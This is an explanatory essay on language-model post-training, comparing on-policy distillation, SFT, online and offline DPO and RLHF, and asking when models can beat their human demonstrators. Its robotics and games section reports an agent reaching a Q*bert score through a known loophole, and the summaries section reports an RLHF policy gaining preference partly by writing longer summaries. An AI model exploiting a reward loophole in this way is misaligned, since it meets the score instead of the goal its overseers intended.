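In on-policy distillation the student writes the whole answer. The teacher, usually a stronger model, then reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi^{e}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

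where $\pi$ is the student and $\pi^{e}$ the teacher. The teacher's log-probability for the student's answer plays the part of a reward. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is higher when the student spreads its probability over many answers, which stops it from always writing the teacher's favourite. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the student gets feedback on each token, whereas a reward model gives one number for the whole answer.

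Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether this method beats SFT when the student can represent its teacher exactly. To ensure that it could, they trained a base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model.

Countdown requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and DeepScaleR contains harder ones. On all three tasks, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. This was true even though answers on DeepScaleR could run to about 8,000 tokens, long enough for many errors to accumulate. The result agrees with the theorem that offline imitation does as well as online imitation in the worst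 case when the expert is realizable.

It may be an easy case, though. A teacher that began as a copy of the student probably still writes much like it, so SFT on the teacher's answers would leave little exposure bias to correct.

SFT fell well short when the student couldn't represent the teacher. On GSM8K the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. On Countdown the student learned from correct solutions instead of another model's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is worthwhile because of misspecification, the student's inability to represent the teacher. But they did not run on-policy distillation in these two cases, so their experiment doesn't show that training on the student's own samples would fix the problem. For evidence that it would, they rely on earlier work, including the Qwen3 technical report, where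 small students learned better from much larger teachers through on-policy distillation than through SFT.

### An advantage with no errors to accumulate

Zhang and colleagues also proved that asking a teacher about the student's own answers can help at horizon one, where the whole answer counts as a single choice. There are no earlier steps in this case, so the benefit can't come from correcting exposure bias.

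Suppose a teacher solves 99 out of 100 puzzles of a certain type by an insight that the student can't reproduce, and one by trial and error. The student can either use trial and error, which works, or guess, which doesn't. There is a 61% chance that 50 demonstrations include no trial and error, in which case the student has no evidence about which of its two options is better. In on-policy distillation, the student tries both, and the teacher gives trial and error a probability of 1% and guessing zero, so one query for each option is enough to show which is better.

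In their theorem, the loss of any offline method can be as large as a constant times

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the student can choose from. $C$ measures how rarely the teacher writes the answers that the student should learn, and is 100 in the example. If the student can represent the teacher and the teacher is optimal, $C$ is one.

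The guarantee for online imitation even covers a method that samples only from the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the samples don't have to come from the latest policy. The benefit in that case comes from the teacher's evaluation of answers the student can write.

The teacher's feedback can also mislead a student whose limits force it to give up reward to get closer to the teacher. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where an answer earns a reward if its vertical coordinate is at least zero. The teacher's answers scatter around the point (−2, 2). One student can move only along the vertical axis, so its answers center on (0, 2) and succeed 97.7% of the time. Another can move only along the diagonal where both coordinates are equal. The closest it can get to the teacher is (0, 0), where it succeeds only half the time, although points further up the diagonal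 would earn more.

A student language model can differ a lot from its teacher without performing much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student on AIME, a maths competition. The two models' distributions of answer length alone differed by 30% in total variation, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. Bounds on the distance between student and teacher, like those in the theory of error accumulation, can therefore greatly overstate the loss in performance.

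Long tasks add a problem, because the teacher has to provide supervision on histories it would never have produced. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prefix trap. It shows that the method works less well when the training histories differ from those the student will encounter, and when the teacher's supervision on them is unreliable. Training only on the student's own histories removes the mismatch but can make the supervision less reliable, especially late in a task.

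Their alternative gives the student the teacher's recorded earlier turns and has it write only the next turn. Training uses early turns more often, because the student's and teacher's histories have diverged less by then. On maths problems with Python and on search tasks, this method matched or beat ordinary on-policy distillation and was at least four times as fast per run. Exposure bias doesn't easily account for this result, because the student lost no accuracy despite never training on continuations of its own earlier turns. It did continue its own tokens within each turn, though, and that may still have helped.

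### Direct preference optimisation

Preferences allow a similar comparison, because developers can use them with or without fresh samples. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual offline method. It treats the policy itself as a reward model and minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

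over recorded pairs, where people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. With $\beta$ at one, suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Their ratio has changed by a factor of four, so the policy's implied prediction is that people choose the preferred answer four times out of five.

The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's probability had halved and the other's had fallen to an eighth. The lost probability must then have gone to other answers, which may not appear in any comparison. Offline training can't directly detect this, whereas an online method would sample those answers and score them.

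Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO but trains on new pairs. The current policy generates several answers, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and the best and worst form a pair. Researchers can therefore compare online and offline training without changing the optimiser.

Early comparisons of online and offline training often changed several things at once, for example by using PPO online and DPO offline. Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a range of explanations for why online training did better, rejected several, and concluded that a policy's own samples are valuable in themselves, but this left open how the samples could help.

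### A matched comparison of online and offline training

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison, using open language models from the Pythia family trained to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. Online and offline DPO used the same settings and number of training steps.

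With GPT-4o judging the summaries, online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training across different amounts of preference data. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels. The training objective, measured directly, improved too, so the gains weren't just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

This is puzzling because offline DPO used the same comparisons, and neither the reward model nor samples from the policy can add information about what people prefer.

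Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the two routes should lead to the same policy. Suppose each possible reward model is the log-probability of some policy, so that $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Fitting it to the comparisons selects one policy, $\hat\pi$. If the reinforcement learning stage has an entropy bonus and no reference model, its best policy is proportional to $e^{r}$. But

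$$e^{r(x,y)}=e^{\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

so reinforcement learning returns the policy that the comparisons had already selected. Offline training would have found it in one step. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies. With a reference model, it also assumes that the best policy is within reach.

They proved a related result about demonstrations. SPIN is a method that treats human answers as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. In a simplified version, the own samples make no difference to the average update, because

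$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0$$

Lowering the probability of every sample in proportion to how often the model produces it changes nothing on average, because the probabilities always add up to one, so only ordinary SFT remains. Fresh samples therefore have no effect by themselves in this case, and need a signal that separates good ones from bad.

### Looking for the cause of the gap

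Since theory predicted that the two methods would perform equally well, Swamy and colleagues looked for the assumption that fails in practice. One possible explanation was that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model, as in the example where probability shifts to answers nobody compared. They accept that this contributes to the gap, but their two methods used the same regulariser and still differed. In other work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

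Extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, the win rate barely changed.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. They built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the SFT model now did about as well as offline DPO, but a further online round still improved the offline DPO policy. They take this improvement as evidence against the varied-data explanation. The results also fit exposure bias, because the offline data already consisted of the SFT model's own text, so fresh samples from that model added little until training had changed the policy.

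Another proposal was that reward models are more accurate than policies on unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models were already more accurate on familiar ones. A standard reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one that added up a policy's log-probabilities token by token, and DPO's version, which uses a reference model, was less accurate still. The three ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many new samples. The advantage on familiar answers might lead to the one on unfamiliar answers, but the proposal doesn't explain why the standard reward model learns more from the same data.

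### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

The explanation Swamy and colleagues favour is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. A reward model reads a finished answer. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its choice must reflect all the ways the answer might continue. In their notation, the value of choosing token $a$ after prefix $s$ is

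$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ continuing }(s,a)}e^{r(y)}$$

Suppose answers to the Moon prompt can start with "People" or "Once", and each start has two possible continuations. The rewards are 2 and 0 after "People", and both are 1 after "Once". The values of the two starts are 2.13 and 1.69, so the ideal policy starts with "People" 61% of the time. The reward model only has to score the four finished answers, but the policy has to give each first word a probability that depends on all four scores. For a 50-word answer and a vocabulary of 10,000, the sum used to compute each first word's value has $10^{196}$ terms.

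On this account, learning a reward model first narrows the search for a good policy. Training fits a simple reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under it. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that would not score well under any simple reward model. With enough comparisons, DPO should find an equally good policy, so the advantage of learning a reward model first should disappear.

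Swamy and colleagues offer evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. But in NVIDIA's work on *Nemotron-Cascade*, which used a wider range of prompts, larger reward models were more accurate, so the result from Swamy and colleagues may hold only for short summaries.

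They also looked for tasks where judging should be as hard as writing. Two-word summaries require almost no planning, and online training improved their win rate by only about 1%. However, this test can't separate their explanation from exposure bias, which should also have almost no effect when the model continues its own text only once.

Their other test is more informative because the summaries kept their normal length. The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To predict this score, a reward model would have to memorise the reference for each post, and anyone who knew the reference could write it out, so judging a summary is about as hard as writing one. Online training did not improve on offline DPO, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, which shows there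 was room to improve.

Training on the model's own samples didn't help in this test, which suggests that such training isn't enough on its own to improve a model. The learned reward model may have been too inaccurate to make the training useful, since memorising references is difficult. The test therefore doesn't rule out exposure bias, but it suggests that the benefit of training on a model's own samples is limited by the accuracy of the reward model.

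### When the policy or the reward model has limits

The argument above assumes that both models can represent the right answer and differ only in how easily they learn it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) analyses what happens when they can't, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Result |
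|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF and DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both |

In the second row, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO may end up with a worse one. Fresh samples don't always fix this for DPO. They can help in the last row, but there online DPO trains on true preferences between the new answers, not a reward model's predictions. This is closer to having people compare the latest model's answers than to training longer on a fixed reward model.

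Shi and colleagues also give an example where both models can represent the truth but a reward model needs less data. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For 10,000 features, ten of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors. With two million comparisons they are 0.005 and 0.007, so they no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The example supports the idea that judging can be easier to learn, and also that the benefit depends on limited data.

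### Can a model undo what it has written?

Swamy and colleagues object more directly to the exposure-bias explanation. The usual argument for closed-loop training is that a learner sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them, but a language model can only add tokens, not remove them. Once it has written that the Moon landing took place in 1959, that date stays in the prefix.

SequenceMatch, which Cundy and Ermon proposed in 2023, lets the model undo a mistake by giving it a backspace token that deletes the previous token. After writing "1959", the model can delete it and try again. In terms of DAgger's bound, a wrong token then does little harm, because an expert could remove it in one step.

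Training on a model's own samples can help even though ordinary chatbots can't delete what they have written, because the model can learn to avoid mistakes instead of recovering from them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often a model reaches useful prefixes from how well it chooses the next token after them. Closed-loop training, in which the model learns from its own samples, can improve either.

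Suppose a model gives a false date in 20% of its answers and later corrects a tenth of those dates, so that 82% of answers end up right. If training halves the number of false dates, 91% end up right. The result is the same if training leaves the number of false dates unchanged but raises the correction rate to 55%. A reward for the whole answer can't distinguish the two improvements. Only the second makes the model better at continuing a bad prefix, but both reduce the number of answers that end up wrong because of one.

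A model can also recover by adding a correction. In the coding run that went wrong for 29 turns, the expert fixed the bug without erasing any of the history. A correction takes only a few tokens in reasoning that the user never sees, but in a two-sentence summary it looks careless and may lower the score.

The most direct evidence so far on whether closed-loop training teaches a model to recover from mistakes comes from the tool-use study, where the version trained with reinforcement learning corrected failed calls more often than the base version. Both versions started from the same mistakes, so the difference can't be explained by the trained version making fewer of them. However, the trained version might simply have been better at using tools in general, and its training signal was not a model of human preferences, as it is in RLHF.

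### Why on-policy training may forget less

Training on a narrow task often damages abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that online reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. One plausible reason is that the model already gives its own samples a reasonable probability, so making some of them more likely changes it less than training it to imitate text from another source.

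*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) studied this in a single 0.6-billion-parameter model. The target task was GSM8K, while TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) measured what the model retained. One SFT run was mild, and another was harsh enough to damage the model. The damaged model then served as a teacher, continuing text that the student had begun.

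| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

On average, the harsh SFT model kept 83% of its original scores on the two retention tests. Its student kept 95%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning kept 99%. Nie argues that the student retained more than its teacher because it was trained on the teacher's guidance only in situations the student itself had produced, and so avoided the bad ones that the teacher tends to produce. But the student's retention scores also lie between those of the teacher and the original model, as they would if the student had moved only part of the way towards the teacher.

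The mild SFT run forgot almost nothing and learned the target task better than reinforcement learning did. The harm in the harsh run therefore came at least partly from training too hard, which complicates any simple contrast between the methods. Sampling from the student did not guarantee success either. A version in which the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, not continuations, collapsed to 4% on GSM8K.

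Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. During training on GSM8K, a student's MMLU score fell by at most 0.5 points under both SFT and on-policy distillation when the teacher had started as a copy of the student. It fell by more than two points under SFT on DeepSeek's answers. Since SFT was the method in both cases, the difference came from the text. Text from a model like the student did little damage, even though the student hadn't written it.

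### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together because they apply under different conditions. Misspecification matters when a teacher rarely writes anything the student could learn to write, even if the answer is a single choice. Learning to judge first helps when data is limited and answers have several steps. Exposure bias also requires answers with several steps, and the model must handle its own prefixes worse than other people's. Less forgetting is a separate benefit that a model could have without any gain on the target task.

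Swamy and colleagues found an advantage from online training when the policy and reward model had the same design, while Zhang and colleagues found none when the student could represent its teacher. These results seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the data differed. Swamy and colleagues had a fixed set of preferences and expected the advantage to vanish with enough of them. Zhang and colleagues could generate as many new demonstrations from the teacher as they wanted, and each gave the student a whole answer to imitate, so there was no hard search for online training to avoid.

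When the reward model is fixed, fresh samples add no new information about people's preferences. They are useful only as a practical way to find out how the reward model scores the policy's current answers. Error accumulation also can't explain every gain from on-policy training, because on-policy training can have an advantage even on single-step tasks, where errors have no later steps to affect.

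To test whether online training helps because it corrects exposure bias or because judging is easy, one could train one model on its own histories and another on clean ones, with the same judge, and then have both continue the same flawed prefixes. Testing on longer tasks wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both should give online training a bigger advantage there. Liao and colleagues ran a comparison similar to the training part of this test for distillation, and training on clean histories worked at least as well. The result might differ for RLHF with a learned reward model, because a reward model doesn't have to show the student what to write next.

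## Can RLHF make a model better than its human demonstrators?

Practising on its own text can help a model write as well as the people it imitates. To write better than they do, it also needs information about which answers are better than theirs. In RLHF, people provide that information by comparing answers, so success depends on how much the demonstrations can be improved and how well people can judge answers they couldn't have written.

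### The ceiling of imitation

In a video game, the score shows which player is better. For a chatbot, researchers usually measure how often people prefer its answers to human ones. Either way, the result depends on which humans the model is compared with. Suppose ten contractors each write an explanation of the Moon landing, and readers' scores for the explanations range from three to nine out of ten, with an average of six. A model that averages seven beats the average demonstration but not the best one. A model that averages 9.2 beats the best demonstration but may not beat the best human writer, who could be someone the company never hired, such as a children's author.

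Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a perfect imitator can't beat the best of the experts it learned from. They assume that $k$ experts answer the same prompts equally often. If expert $i$ earns an average reward of $R(f_i)$, the imitator $\hat f$ earns

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that perfectly imitates several experts performs at their average, which can't exceed the best expert's performance, so more data from the same experts doesn't help. This limit applies only when all the experts answer the same prompts. If a doctor writes all the medical answers and a lawyer writes all the legal ones, a model that copies both perfectly would beat each of them on a mix of medical and legal questions.

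Comparisons can help a model exceed its demonstrators because a contractor who could only write an answer worth six out of ten may still recognise one worth nine. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between zero and ten, so the average is five. If a judge who never errs picks the better of two answers, the chosen answers average 6.7. A judge who is right 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, brings the average to 5.8, and one who chooses at random leaves it at five. Picking the best of nine without error brings it to 9.0. The model could already produce all of these answers, but training on the judge's choices can make the better ones more common.

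### How accurate the learned reward must be

Demonstrations alone leave the reward uncertain. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero for everything, which makes any demonstration look optimal. A single comparison rules out this reward, because the preferred option must score higher than the other.

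Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculated how quickly comparisons could narrow the space of possible rewards. If each comparison cut that space at random, $\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$ comparisons would be enough to remove $x$% of it, so seven would remove 99%. They acknowledge that nobody can choose comparisons this way in practice.

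They also proved a condition that guarantees a learner will beat its demonstrators. The learned reward for a state $s$ is a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s)=w^{T}\phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one ($\|w\|_1\le 1$). The true reward is $R^*(s)=\hat R(s)+\epsilon(s)$, so $\epsilon(s)$ is the error in that state. The theorem guarantees that $J(\hat\pi\mid R^*)>J(\mathcal D\mid R^*)$ if

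$$J(\pi^*_{R^*}\mid R^*)-J(\mathcal D\mid R^*)\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $J(\pi\mid R^*)$ is the total true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least zero and less than one.
- $J(\mathcal D\mid R^*)$ is the average total true reward of the demonstrations $\mathcal D$.
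- $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy, and $\pi^*_{R^*}$ is the best possible policy under the true reward.
- $\epsilon_\Phi=\|\Phi_{\pi^*_{R^*}}-\Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty$ measures how differently those two policies behave. $\Phi_\pi$ lists the discounted total of each feature that a policy can expect, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap on any one feature.
- $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error, in either direction, that the learned reward makes in any state.

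The left side is how far the demonstrators fall short of the best policy, and the right side is the most the learner can fall short of it. Because the weights add up to at most one, differences in features account for at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ of the learner's shortfall. The discounted reward errors add up to at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ for any policy, and they count twice because the learned reward may be too high for the learner's policy and too low for the best one.

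In the following example, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best policy earns 8 and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 0.5.

| Demonstrators' average | Their shortfall | Largest reward error | Limit on learner's shortfall | Is the learner sure to beat them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 0.15 | 3.5 | No |

In the top row, the learner earns at least 5.5, which is more than the demonstrators' 5. In the middle row, it also earns at least 5.5, but the demonstrators earn 6. The learner might still beat them, since it could earn up to 8. So guaranteeing that the learner beats better demonstrators requires a more accurate reward. The guarantee also covers only the average demonstration. To be sure of beating a best demonstration worth 7, the learner in this example would need a reward error below 0.025.

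The theorem is hard to apply to chatbots. Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to one, which makes the right side infinite. Treating a whole answer as a single action, with $\gamma$ at zero, avoids this and makes the error term $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty$, where $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any possible answer. One string of nonsense with a very high score would make this term very large, even if the policy never wrote it. Harmless errors also increase the bound. In the example, a reward that is 0.1 too low in every state would still rank all policies correctly, but it would add 2 to the bound. A policy trained on a reward model that fails the condition can therefore still beat the human demonstrators.

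### Learning to beat demonstrations in robotics and games

Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. The robot learned to land upright and flip again. The experiment shows that comparisons can teach a skill nobody has demonstrated, but without a demonstration to compare against, it can't show how far RLHF exceeds a demonstrator. With about 1,300 comparisons, they also taught an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars, although it had trouble when the background changed.

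A reward model must also be able to represent the behaviour people recognise. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes teaching the same kind of robot to do double backflips using 300 human comparisons. Training failed when the reward model scored each moment separately, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

Atari games allow a more exact test because they have scores. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, fits a reward model to pairs of clips from them using the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trains a policy on that reward. Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game, which gives 66 pairs of demonstrations, and excluded the score from the reward model's input.

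The demonstrators were partly trained AI agents, and most of them played badly. The table therefore includes, where available, the best demonstration from an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), whose demonstrators played much better.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 |
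| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | – |

T-REX beat the best demonstration it had received in seven of the eight games. Of the seven games with a stronger demonstration for comparison, it beat that demonstration only in Breakout. These results come from the best of three training runs per game, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

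When trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best novice score in three of five games. On Video Pinball, it scored 20,000, compared with the best novice's 4,210. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and it also lost on Ms Pacman. Both games involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals at once. Hero, the only game in the table where T-REX failed, is similar.

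All those rankings came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also had crowd workers rank the AI agents' games by watching pairs of videos, and used the most common of six answers for each pair. The workers' choices matched the true scores on 59–88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, but more than doubled the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider, where they were right on only 63% of pairs.

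### Rankings without human judges

Brown, Goo and Niekum later removed the human judge. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), first clones the demonstrator. It then makes the clone take random actions part of the time and assumes that more random actions mean worse play, so a game with 25% random actions ranks above one with 50%. Finally, it applies T-REX to these rankings.

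Brown and colleagues reported that D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. In Breakout, it scored 95 against 59. Its score of 22,544 on Q*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. That is a success by the game's score, but probably not for anyone who wanted the game played well.

These results mean that the earlier claim that inverse reinforcement learning can't exceed the demonstrations holds only if it has no other information. D-REX replaces human comparisons with an assumption about what makes play worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether this assumption holds in more complex tasks. If someone consistently plays badly, for example by always walking into the same wall, some random moves might even help. The paper also objects that T-REX and D-REX train on a fixed reward, which may be wrong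 in states that the demonstrations never reached.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

The best-known comparison of language models with human demonstrations dates from 2020 and used models much weaker than today's. Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and a human-written one. The contractors preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, but preferred the summary from a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time.

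An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, but partly by writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, contractors preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without the correction. The reward model rewarded length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

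Contractors also graded summaries out of seven. They gave full marks to 23% of the human summaries, 20% of the supervised model's and 45% of the RLHF model's. The RLHF model got full marks about twice as often as the people who wrote the demonstrations, while the supervised model came close to their level, as expected if imitation limits a model to the quality of its demonstrations.

The human summaries were easy to beat, though. Reddit users had written them for their own posts and presumably expected readers to have the post in front of them, but the contractors judged how well each summary informed someone who had not seen the post. For example, one user was about to go on his first ever date, but his own summary made it sound like a first date after a three-year relationship. The RLHF model's summary was clearer on this point.

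Stiennon and colleagues had no equally large set of high-quality demonstrations to use as a baseline, because collecting their preference comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of contractors' time. SFT on carefully written summaries might have closed some of the gap with RLHF.

Contractors also rated the RLHF model's summaries of news articles, and scored them almost as highly as the human references. The model nearly matched one of the same size that had learned from those references, even though it had trained only on Reddit posts and its summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. The test shows that the skill transfers to a new kind of text, but because the news references were weak too, it doesn't show how RLHF compares with expert writers.

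For RLHF to exceed the demonstrations, the reward model must be able to rank answers that are already better than most of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries from their RLHF models. The reward models agreed with contractors' preferences on 62% of these pairs. The supervised model's log-probabilities did no better than chance, which illustrates the limit of imitation. Those probabilities measure how typical a summary is of human writing, and among summaries of this quality, the more typical ones were no longer better.

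Developers train newer models' maths and coding skills largely with verifiable rewards, so results in those skills don't establish how far RLHF can take a model beyond human experts.

### Beating the players by imitating them

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform the best of the experts who produced its data, which Zhang and colleagues call "transcendence." To test for it, they trained small language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another, and 1500 for a third. The training data contained the moves and results, but no ratings.

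They then changed the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choices. At a temperature of one, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At this setting, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

This works because choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a vote among the players. Suppose three players, in the same position, each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that the other two never make. A model that imitates the three perfectly plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 20% of the time. If it always plays its most probable move instead, it finds the good move every time, even though each player usually blunders.

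Lowering the temperature made a large difference in only a few positions, as expected if it mostly prevents occasional blunders. According to the chess program Stockfish, it raised the low-rated model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most players share. If all three players in the example had the same favourite blunder, the imitator would give it a probability of 60% and then play it every time, so it would play worse than any of them. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that weaker players' errors are closer to random noise. They also stress that their result is about removing errors and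 is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

They found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer reading-comprehension questions, but that test didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from. A good long answer can begin in many ways, so always choosing the most common next word is a poor way to find the best one. It also made early language models repeat themselves.

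Low temperature can't explain the RLHF result on Reddit summaries either. Stiennon and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model because that worked best, so the supervised models already had whatever benefit voting provides. Contractors still preferred the human summaries to those written by the large supervised model.

### When the judges are unreliable too

The judging tasks so far have been fairly easy. A contractor can check a short summary against a post in about a minute, but a long program or a mathematical argument may contain errors that nobody notices. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites work that found flaws in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless. It examines what happens to SFT and preference training when both the demonstrations and the comparisons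 are unreliable.

In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the fallible humans. It wrote the demonstrations, and a classifier built from the same small model compared the answers. A larger model, with up to 70 billion parameters, was trained on these demonstrations and comparisons. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely, all of which had correct or reference answers.

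SFT alone produced a model better than its demonstrator on every task. The model was already more capable than the smaller model that served as its demonstrator, and imitation brought out some of that ability. But the larger model also copied some of the demonstrator's errors and did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers.

Ye and colleagues ran several rounds of DPO, each with new answers from the latest model and new comparisons. This preference training brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, although it should have closed the gap. Fresh samples were evidently not enough, but DPO did improve the same SFT model on the maths task when the researchers replaced the unreliable judge with one that always chose the better answer.

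They trace the failure to the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, for moving away from the SFT model. A weak penalty let the model overoptimise, so it got worse as it followed the judge's mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to the SFT model to unlearn the errors it had copied. With a perfect judge, weaker penalties consistently gave better results.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of unreliable comparisons to improve the demonstrations. The SFT model writes a new version of each demonstration, which replaces the original if the judge prefers it. The researchers then train a new SFT model on the revised data and repeat the process.

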